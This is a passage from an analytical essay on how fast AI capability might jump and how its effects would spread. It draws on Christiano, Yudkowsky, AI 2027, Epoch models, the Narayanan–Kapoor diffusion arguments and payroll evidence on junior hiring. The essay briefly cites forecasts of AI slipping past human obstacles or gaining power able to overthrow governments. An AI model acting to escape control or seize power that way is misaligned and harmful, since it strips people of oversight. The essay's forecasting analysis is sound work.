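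Yudkowsky's other objection is that bureaucracy would limit AI's effect on the world outside the laboratory. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so AI that designed one in an hour would change little. An AI that can drive still needs permission to use the roads. He expected output to stay close to its old trend until some system was strong enough to get around such obstacles, and he expected the results to be fatal.

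The historical examples show that Christiano's second step is not a general law. They do not show that AI will resemble a nuclear pile, and language models have earned money well before matching experts at most work. The objection about delays is stronger because it holds even if capability improves smoothly. Weak AI can transform the economy before strong AI arrives only if there is enough time between them. Ten years might be enough, but ten months almost certainly would not be. Christiano's argument is therefore much weaker if the research feedback loop shortens the intermediate stages.

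### AI research before other work

The gap would look even shorter from outside the AI companies. The public could see a sudden change after researchers at the companies had watched a long build-up. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so by the time it could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than 20 per cent of AI research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives a 25 per cent chance that AI would go from 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than a year, and a 50 per cent chance that it would do so in less than three. For going from 20 to 100 per cent automation of AI research, he gives only a 10 per cent chance of less than a year and a 30 per cent chance of less than three. All these probabilities assume that AI matches people at cognitive work by 2100.

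*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in 2025, is the best-known worked example. AI systems take over coding and then AI research at a fictional company, OpenBrain, which keeps its strongest systems for its own use and releases weaker ones to the public. Over the course of 2027, AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all cognitive work. Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, called his earlier forecast of the years to 2026 garbled in places but basically reasonable.

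AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions rather than categories would have given 75 per cent, though the group considered that a worse indicator. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the group calculated, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would hold progress back until automation made up for it.

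By November their outlook had changed. They wrote in an update, quoted by thezvi, that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimate for Anthropic was right. Kokotajlo had thought there was only about a 4 per cent chance that benchmark trends would speed up as they did. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The group's members gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

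The five-month lead concerns how much AI speeds up research at one company, while the earlier grading covered many predictions about the whole field, so the lead does not show that the rest of the scenario has caught up. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives evidence that it has not, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam suggests that benchmarks favour neat tasks because a computer has to mark them.

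Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable detail, so his finding and METR's could both be correct. If his evidence applies generally, though, it supports premise 2 but weakens premise 1. AI that struggles with messy work would not change the economy much, but it would also struggle with AI research, which is messy too.

### Whether AI can learn without wide use

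Companies could keep the world unchanged by holding back their best systems, but only if those systems can become good without customers. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Narayanan co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, whose forecast of slow diffusion conflicts with premise 3.

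Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A system that books travel or drives a car has to learn from unusual cases, often inside organisations doing real work. Collecting that experience takes time, and people are reluctant to let an unreliable system practise on them. The problem is worse where mistakes do more harm. A research tool that writes a poor summary wastes a few minutes, but a shopping agent can waste its owner's money. If Narayanan is right, AI cannot become broadly capable in private, so the world will change as the systems learn.

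Cotra thinks training in games, computer code and simulations might replace much of this experience. After ten million attempts at video games, a system might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work instead of ten million. She suspects today's systems are unreliable mainly because they are bad at noticing their own errors and at learning from few examples. If those abilities reached human level, reliability could improve in many occupations at once. In the meantime, companies could sell just enough to keep investors interested and use their AI mostly for research. They might not bother to perfect a personal assistant that would be much easier to build after the jump.

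Narayanan named results that would change his mind. One would be AI developing a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Another would be a general assistant that worked well enough, without special preparation, for people to trust it with their emails and flight bookings. He would also see it as strong evidence if AI systems inside the companies were leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money.

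The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's report that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research and development is partial evidence for the last of these, but it does not show that AI controls purchasing or budgets. The mathematical proofs did not depend on customers, though Narayanan's speed limit should also matter least in mathematics, because a computer can check the answer. Usefulness can even fall as intelligence rises. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness. That is one user's opinion, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that gains in capability always bring almost equal gains in usefulness for ordinary work.

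Narayanan's view has changed little. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he still expects the main effects to take decades rather than months or years. He also told Cotra that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. This supports premise 2, since an economy that adopts AI slowly will still look familiar during a jump.

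Cotra replied that he was asking when AI would replace the last job, while she was asking where the first explosive consequence would occur. Regulation and cautious customers delay helpful uses but do little to slow criminals. Almost everyone could therefore be right to expect gradual change in their own workplace while a few people used the new capability to do great damage.

### The slower route through chips and robots

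In 80,000 Hours' slower scenario, which takes 5 to 20 years, companies reinvest their earnings in chips and later in robots. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run might earn $20 or more if it could do a knowledge worker's job, so its owner would want to buy more chips. In the past, each doubling of investment in chips has increased computing power roughly fivefold. More chips would run more AI systems and train better ones.

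Robots would remove the next obstacle, which is that software alone cannot build a factory. Doubling the number of factories does not ordinarily double output, because there are no extra people to work in them. If factories could also make robot workers, the economy could double both its factories and its workforce. When Epoch AI's researchers added a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 to a standard growth model, output in the model grew by 30 per cent a year.

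Epoch's GATE model combines AI development with a model of the whole economy. It starts when AI can do 10 per cent of economically important tasks, and higher earnings then pay for more computing power and further automation. Todd reports that, with the default assumptions, world output doubles within five years and is growing at 20 per cent a year by then. After fifteen years, output is 30 times its starting size and growing at 50 per cent a year, and there are 500 billion AI workers. This scenario would easily pass Christiano's test, because output would double in under four years long before it doubled in a single year.

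It would also look nothing like the present. AI data centres use about 1 per cent of electricity, so if their consumption doubled every year, within seven years they would need more than all the electricity now generated. People would see power stations and chip plants going up, or see the expansion stop for lack of them. Todd says growth remains very fast even when the model includes additional frictions. But he acknowledges that most economists doubt such growth will happen, and that financial market prices did not seem to reflect it when he wrote. He thinks economists' forecasts are modest largely because they assume AI will help workers rather than replace them.

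Todd's intermediate scenario, in which the software loop starts only in the 2030s, combines this slow beginning with a fast end. Companies find it harder to add computing power, but AI's earnings and scientific contributions keep attracting investment until researchers overcome the last obstacles or find a new approach. People would have several years of obvious change in which to prepare.

That world might not pass Christiano's test, because AI could transform many offices and earn vast sums while world output grew far more slowly than 19 per cent a year. The timing also looks less certain than when Todd wrote. He put the gain in AI researchers' productivity at perhaps 3 to 30 per cent, well below what METR's estimate for Anthropic now implies.

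### The world at the end of 2026

The AI industry itself has changed greatly. By late 2025, according to figures collected by 80,000 Hours, OpenAI alone had committed to about a trillion dollars of spending, mostly on computing infrastructure. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had more than doubled its data-centre revenue in each of the previous three years. Yet revenue may not be keeping pace with capability. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) covers an interview in which one topic was why AI revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that progress had doubled. Christiano's 2018 argument implies that better systems should earn proportionately more. A widening gap would be consistent with companies becoming better at research faster than they are becoming useful to customers, though price competition could also cause it.

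Politics has also changed more than it would for an ordinary new product. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is in the reading list for The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. In November the market fell so far that President Trump stepped in to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Huang has since testified before Congress. American security agencies and eight large technology companies have made statements about recent advances in breaking encryption, and the companies and the government are urging a rapid move to new methods.

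The wider economy has changed little by comparison. Annual growth is nowhere near 19 per cent, AI has not caused mass unemployment, and most firms have not rebuilt their operations around it. Mounk recalls that in 2017 someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and promised that robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months. He observes that California's housing crisis in 2026 is as bad as ever.

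Growth and productivity data can show that the economy has not been transformed yet, but they cannot show how close a transformation is. Normal growth is therefore weak evidence that none is coming. In the worked example above, AI adds only 2.4 per cent to output four years before the economy doubles in a single year. An effect of that size is hard to distinguish from an ordinary boom, and official statistics arrive late. The same figures would fit a world in which AI became a large but unremarkable industry.

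Christiano expected people to become alarmed after AI had already changed the world. In 2026 many people are alarmed although their own lives have changed little. They are reacting to proofs, security breaches and what AI companies report about themselves. Yudkowsky warned in 2021 that alarm might not lead to preparation. He pointed out that governments were plainly worried during the Covid pandemic, yet regulators moved slowly and rich countries that had their vaccines did not rush to build more factories.

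### How far the premise holds

If a jump began in 2027 or 2028, it would meet an economy much like the present one, because world output no longer has time to double over four years beforehand. Christiano now takes this order of events seriously. Patel summarises his view as a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. The economy could still pass Christiano's old test afterwards if a shortage of machines and factories held growth to 20 or 30 per cent for several years, but the transformation would then follow the most powerful AI.

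A jump would not completely surprise governments and investors, so the premise that society has not yet changed is already partly false for politics and financial markets. The premise becomes weaker with each year that the jump is delayed, and in Todd's version of the 2030s it holds mainly for things that are slow to replace, such as factories and legal systems. It does not hold if chips and robots drive the change, as in GATE.

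If society had already begun to change before the fastest phase of AI progress, the difference would matter most for jobs and public institutions. Workers would lose or change their jobs over years, and governments could try out new taxes, benefits and rules before that phase. The danger to the balance of power would also change. Todd associates a fast takeoff with a sudden loss of control or concentration of power, and a slow one with people gradually losing influence. In a slow takeoff, a country's stock of chips, electricity and robots would matter more than one company's brief lead in software.

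The risks from computer attacks and biological weapons depend less on the premise, because an attacker can use AI even if the rest of the economy has not adopted it. A slower change could still help defenders. Narayanan argues that if weak systems spread first, society can build up something like an immune system against small versions of a threat before it faces a large one. That requires defenders to use the time, and he told Cotra that the world was already in a terrible position on pandemics, even without AI.

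## How a new capability reaches those who would use it

An attacker with access to a new AI model can start using it the same day, while a hospital that wants to use it to help with diagnosis may need years. Six steps lie between a finished model and its full use in the economy, and some users can skip most of them.

| Step | How long it takes now | Could it take days? |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company that built it | No wait once training ends | It already does |
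| Restricted access for chosen customers | Usually weeks or months, as the company decides | Yes |
| Public release | About a day once the company decides | It already does |
| Enough chips to run it widely | The world's stock doubles about every seven months | Only by taking chips from other work |
| A price below the alternative | Already reached for some short tasks | Yes, where the AI is reliable |
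| Work reorganised around it | Years to decades | Only if the AI can do a job as it stands |

The company that built the model largely controls the first three steps. It may restrict access because it fears misuse, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. During a capability jump, it would have another reason to hold a model back, because chips that serve customers cannot run research at the same time. The public might then not get a capability until several versions after it first appeared.

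AI companies already replace their models faster than many customers can test them. GPT-5 lasted four months, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable*. If its successors lasted as long, a hospital that spent a year checking a model would approve one that was three generations old.

### Rivals and open-weight models

A company can restrict its own model but cannot stop others from building a similar one. Epoch AI estimates that, for 2026, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the strongest models. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall them.

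If the four months are counted from public release, they leave out any time the developer spent using the model privately. For example, if a developer kept a model private for three months and an open-weight model matched it four months after release, the developer would have had a seven-month lead.

A four-month lag would matter much more during a jump. If progress became ten times as fast, a rival four months behind would be missing more than three years of progress at the old pace. The lag could also change. Developers of open-weight models could use AI systems to do research too, though probably on fewer chips. They can also train their models on the answers of a stronger public model, but they would lose this option if the leading company stopped releasing its best models. The present lag is therefore a reasonable guide to how long restricted access would work today, but a poor one during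 a jump.

### How many workers the chips could supply

Even after a public release, customers have to share a limited number of chips. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates how many people's work OpenAI could have done with GPT-5, counting only tasks GPT-5 could do.

The calculation starts with how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for running its models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated actual use. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus an allowance for software that calls the model directly, that comes to about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 19 trillion.

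It is harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of 80 million workers. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour, which would give OpenAI only 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Chan and colleagues' higher figure of 20 million AI researchers comes from a similar calculation that assumes fewer tokens per working day.

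Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. But if a billion people worldwide do office work, a rough figure chosen for illustration, OpenAI could have matched only 0.7 per cent of them. Much of its capacity was already being used to answer ChatGPT's users, so new employers would have had to outbid those users.

Growth in chips and efficiency changes the figures within a year. The table starts from 7 million and holds the workers' quality at GPT-5's level.

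| Growth over twelve months | AI workforce | Share of a billion office workers |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the chips, 3 times the copies per chip | 42 million | 4% |
| 3.3 times the chips, 3 times the copies per chip | 69 million | 7% |
| 3.3 times the chips, 10 times the copies per chip | 231 million | 23% |
| No new chips, 27 times the copies per chip | 189 million | 19% |
| 3.3 times the chips, 27 times the copies per chip | 624 million | 62% |

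The second row is closest to recent trends. It assumes that OpenAI's chips grow as fast as the world's stock, and that each chip can run three times as many copies after a year, slightly below the pace that 80,000 Hours reports. The first row assumes slower chip growth. OpenAI's spending on computing roughly doubled in the year to mid-2025, from $6 billion to $13 billion. The tenfold gain in the third row is the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, but it measures training efficiency, so it may overstate how many more copies companies can run. The last two rows describe a jump in which three years of efficiency gains arrive in one.

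On recent trends, one company could go from doing 0.7 per cent of the world's office work to doing 7 per cent in a year, if AI could do that work. Other companies would add to the total. Google's models were already processing about 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025. But the starting figure is uncertain by more than a year's growth. Applying the second row to Epoch AI's whole interval gives between 4 million and 3 billion workers. Companies might also use the efficiency gains to run larger models that think for longer, which would give them fewer but better workers.

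OpenAI could have increased its supply within days by moving chips from research to customers. Epoch AI estimates that about 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing power went to running models, so using all of it for that purpose would have raised the supply from 7 million to about 16 million. But this would have stopped the research that a jump depends on.

A shortage of chips would slow the spread of AI through offices, but it would hardly affect a small group, which would need very few of them. Running a thousand AI workers would have taken one seven-thousandth of OpenAI's supply in 2025.

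### When AI is cheaper than a person

In Epoch AI's example, a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging. GPT-5 could do the same work for $1 to $10, at a price of $10 per million tokens.

This comparison assumes that the AI succeeds. If each attempt has only a one-in-twenty chance of success, the average cost of a success is $20 to $200, not counting the cost of paying a person to find the attempt that worked. Better reliability can therefore cut the real cost of a success much faster than cheaper chips can, and could do so overnight with the release of a new model.

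If AI could do a billion jobs but there were only enough chips to run 70 million AI workers, suppliers would have little reason to charge much less than a human wage. The first customers would be those who gained the most from each AI worker. Ordinary firms might find AI too expensive even though it cost very little to run.

### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects would arrive gradually however fast AI methods improved. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor.

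*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, sometimes through changes in laws and habits. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each stage: language models, a code editor that uses them, individuals making simple apps with the editor, and extreme personalisation of software.

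Electrification is the main historical example. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, productivity statistics still showed little sign of electric power. Factory owners gained little by just installing electricity. To benefit, they had to redesign their buildings around production lines, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew the right arrangement in advance, so industries had to find it by experiment.

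Concern about safety slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as those that predict crime or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution can make sense. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it looked more accurate by flagging cases that doctors already suspected.

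Counting users can also make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that making a product available is different from people using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. Most American doctors used AI by 2024, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11 to 12 per cent in a year.

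They also argued that even if AI could improve its own design, this could not remove obstacles that lie outside the system. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did achieve recursive self-improvement.

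An essay in Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, similarly places the industry in the first five years of a 50-year process. But the forty years electricity took are weak evidence that AI will take as long. Factory owners had to replace buildings and machines that still worked, while most offices already have the computers and connections that AI needs. The example of electricity does show that a better technology can be available long before anyone knows how to organise work around it, and a jump in capability would not change that by itself.

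### An AI that fills an existing job

The main reply comes from Todd, who expects digital workers to fit into existing jobs. An employer could give one the same emails, files and instructions as the person it replaced. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman writes that earlier technologies made employers adapt jobs to the machine, but AI might adapt to the job. A few firms could also adopt AI quickly and take business from cautious rivals, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that a gradual start would not show that AI will keep spreading as past technologies did.

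Remote freelance work is a good test of this reply, because the client only sends instructions and receives the finished work, and so has almost nothing to reorganise. Yet AI could not simply take over these jobs, since it was still failing at more than 95 per cent of such projects, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), published in April.

But the result does not support Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation either. AI could not do the work, and a capability jump might remove that obstacle. If the failure rate fell from 95 to 20 per cent in a few months, clients could switch without redesigning anything. Companies have also released new models since the April figure.

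Few people used the thinking models when they had to select them from a menu. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think for longer. Part of the slow uptake therefore came from a fault in the product, which OpenAI fixed in one release, rather than from people's habits.

Unwritten knowledge is a more serious obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation. New employees usually learn it within months by watching colleagues and asking questions, and an AI that learned as well as a person might take no longer. Epoch AI suggests that millions of copies could share what each had learned. But firms might refuse to let a supplier share their secrets, so each could still have to train its own copy.

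Formal permission is even harder to get. An AI that knew everything a doctor knows would not have a medical licence, and a court could not hold it responsible for a death. Jobs also involve more than their titles suggest. The sociologist Karen Levy, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, points out that truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, guard the cargo, make repairs and deal with customers. An AI that could drive on the motorway would do only part of the job.

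The reply is therefore strongest for services that a client can buy from outside and check easily, such as translation or routine programming. Adopting AI for these services might take months once it became reliable, or as long as it took to supply the chips. The reply is weak where the law requires a person or where the work includes physical tasks.

### More code, but few more products

Results so far have lagged behind both capability and use. OpenAI calls the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it a "capability overhang". More than 2 million businesses use ChatGPT each week, twice as many as a year earlier, but OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* says that access alone will not bring broad economic gains, even though the company sells access.

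Surveys by the US Census Bureau show slower growth. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50 per cent in early 2031. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because adoption often speeds up after a slow start. The surveys count a firm that uses AI every hour the same as one that uses it now and then, so they could miss rapid change within firms.

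Software is the best place to look for quick results, because programmers were early users and need no licence. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

If writing code takes 36 per cent of the effort behind a release, and AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, the whole release takes about 77 per cent as much effort as before. The same team can then produce 30 per cent more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only about 56 per cent more, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade someone to use it.

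Code activity is only a rough measure of speed, and the real shares are unknown. But the finding fits Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that AI tends to speed up parts of the work that were not holding it back. This is fairly strong evidence that a jump limited to coding would bring much smaller gains in useful software. It is weaker evidence about a broad jump, in which AI could also do the testing, planning and selling. Even then, customers would have limited time to try new products.

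### Uses that need many parties and uses that need one

Narayanan and Kapoor note that the organisational and legal changes needed for diffusion often require collective action. Before AI can diagnose patients on its own, a regulator has to approve it, a hospital has to buy it, an insurer has to accept it, and doctors and patients have to trust it. If each of the five had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all five would agree in that time would be about 17 per cent.

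The arithmetic works the other way when a single user is enough to do serious harm. If each of 100 criminal groups has a 2 per cent chance of using a new capability within a year, again independently, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. This can happen even if nearly all of them are slow, incompetent or uninterested. Both examples use invented numbers, but they show why typical adoption rates are a poor guide to when the first serious misuse will occur.

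Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when someone deploys it, so society has many chances to shape the outcome. But attackers also deploy AI, and they do so without asking a hospital or regulator for permission. The analysis also leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and different pressures. The forecast that adoption will take decades therefore does not cover militaries, which are some of the most powerful users and could act on a single order.

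A trader can also act alone, because the exchange already exists and other people are already willing to trade. Only the trader's own program has to change. Automated high-speed trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices. New curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, came only afterwards. A government office may likewise be able to use AI under its existing powers.

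Someone who can act alone may still fail. An attacker needs a vulnerable target, and someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skills. Some uses that require no one else's permission are harmless. A mathematician can prove a theorem, and a software company can fix a flaw in its own product, although its customers then have to install the fix.

A firm may need years to rebuild its work around AI, but it can stop hiring tomorrow because it expects to need fewer people. It can do this without the agreement of its competitors, employees or regulators, and before the AI is able to do the job.

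## Jobs, wages and financial markets

The easiest way for a firm to shrink is to hire fewer people. Suppose 150 of an office's 1,000 employees leave each year to retire or take other jobs. If the firm hires 50 people instead of 150, its staff falls by 10 per cent without any dismissals, but its openings fall by two thirds. Job seekers would feel the change long before the total number of jobs looked unusual.

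### From slower hiring to weaker spending

New graduates would be affected most, because they need an opening while people with jobs can stay where they are. Employers also have a reason to cut entry-level jobs first. Junior staff often do tasks that follow written rules and are checked by someone senior, and AI tends to be good at this kind of work.

Layoffs begin when a firm wants to shrink faster than people leave. With a complete hiring freeze, the office in the example would lose 15 per cent of its staff in one year and 28 per cent in two. To cut 30 per cent of its jobs within a year, it would have to dismiss about 150 people, but with a little over two years it could make the same cut without dismissing anyone.

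Employers next hold down pay, usually by offering smaller rises and paying new recruits less, since they seldom cut the salaries of existing staff. People who have lost their jobs spend less, and people who fear losing theirs put off buying a car or a house. Shops, builders and restaurants then lose customers and cut their own hiring, so the damage can reach people whose work AI cannot do.

In a jump, these steps could overlap. A household that reads about layoffs elsewhere may cut its spending before its own employer has decided whether to lay anyone off.

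### Young workers in exposed jobs

American payroll records offer the most detailed evidence on the early steps. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, month by month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

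The employment gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI is 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of young people in exposed jobs lost them. The gap came from differences in hiring. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

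Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay, which excludes the bonuses and shares that matter a great deal in some of these jobs.

Other studies have found a few signs of the later steps. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study that found tentative evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California. Azar and colleagues estimated that average wages in exposed firms had fallen by 4.5 per cent and starting wages for junior posts by 6.3 per cent.

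### AI or remote work

Nobody has established how much of the fall in junior hiring AI caused. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of it to remote work. Beginners may learn more slowly and be harder to supervise when their colleagues are at home, which would lead firms to prefer experienced recruits. Jobs that people can do at home also tend to be jobs that AI can affect (the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77), so in a study that looks only at AI, the effect of remote work may appear to be an effect of AI.

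Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, a large increase in exposure to either predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

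The timing also supports them. Junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. In a study described by Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

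Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations only from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points, while adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced it to 9.1 points. With education, remote work and interest rates all included, the gap was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But the adjustment for education may hide some of AI's own effect, because AI seems to be best at the kind of written knowledge that people learn for a degree.

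One study counts young workers in each occupation, while the other measures how new hires divide between junior and senior people. The payroll gap kept widening in 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end, which is some evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation. The causes may reinforce each other. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work split junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which AI could then take over.

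A weak labour market probably also explains part of the fall. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young people without degrees, who are considerably less likely to work in AI-exposed jobs. The payroll data are therefore good evidence that losses can appear in hiring before layoffs, but they do not reliably measure the size of AI's effect. They also cover a period of gradual adoption, so they cannot show how large the losses would be if AI capability jumped.

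### What employers and economists expect

Employers expect AI to have small effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. ITPro puts the expected cut at 1.75 million jobs, which implies a workforce of 250 million, roughly that of the four countries combined.

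These executives were presumably thinking of AI that improves at roughly its current pace. They also used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so they may not be good judges of what a much better system could do in their firms.

Official scenarios leave a large gap between modest growth and extreme outcomes. A chart by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which 80,000 Hours reproduces, shows three AI scenarios. In one, AI raises annual growth in output per person from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent for ten years, which would leave people about 2 per cent richer than they would otherwise have been. The other two are explosive growth and human extinction. A jump that put millions of people out of work and then levelled off would not resemble any of the three.

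Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies such scenarios, thinks all cognitive jobs would be at risk once AI systems could create better successors. In an interview with the Darden School of Business, he said the process might take from days to years, or might not happen at all. He gave no figure for unemployment and recommended planning for several scenarios.

### Why some wages could rise first

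Korinek also expects physical work to become more valuable. When machines took over much physical labour, mental work became scarcer and better paid. If AI took over mental work, physical work would become scarcer and better paid instead.

Suppose that of every $100 spent on a building, $40 goes to design, planning and paperwork and $60 to work on site. AI then makes the office work almost free. Builders can offer lower prices, so more people want buildings. Training a new electrician takes several years, so those already working can charge more. In the extreme case, site costs could rise by two thirds, from $60 to $100, and the building would cost about as much as before.

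Todd expects a general wage boom of this sort in the early stages, including in blue-collar jobs. It could also happen in offices, where an experienced lawyer who checks AI's work might become more valuable as the number of drafts grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40 in occupations where people mostly use AI as an assistant, but they have not found a matching rise in base pay. There is little sign of the wage boom so far.

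The boom could also be brief or fail to reach most manual workers. Office workers who lose their incomes will order fewer new kitchens, so electricians gain only if spending on data centres, factories and other projects rises by more than household spending on such work falls. Some displaced office workers would eventually train for manual jobs, and high wages would encourage companies to develop robots. Carers and cleaners would face new competitors much sooner than electricians, because their jobs usually require no licence or long training.

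### The same job losses at different speeds

The American labour force has about 170 million people. About 60 million hold jobs they could do entirely from home, which is used here as a rough count of office jobs. In this example, AI displaces a tenth of these workers, or 6 million, at a steady rate over twelve months, and each month one in ten of the displaced people still out of work finds another job. Roughly a quarter of unemployed Americans find work each month in ordinary times, so the one-in-ten rate assumes a much weaker job market.

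The calculation is:

people still out of work = (jobs lost per month ÷ r) × (1 − (1 − r)^months)

where r is the share who find work each month. After twelve months, 3.6 million people would still be out of work, which would raise the unemployment rate by 2.1 percentage points. The table spreads the same 6 million job losses over longer periods, and the last column halves the monthly rate of rehiring.

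| Period of displacement | Jobs lost per month | Rise in unemployment rate if 10% find work each month | Rise if 5% find work each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 500,000 | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 3 years | 167,000 | 1.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 years | 100,000 | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |
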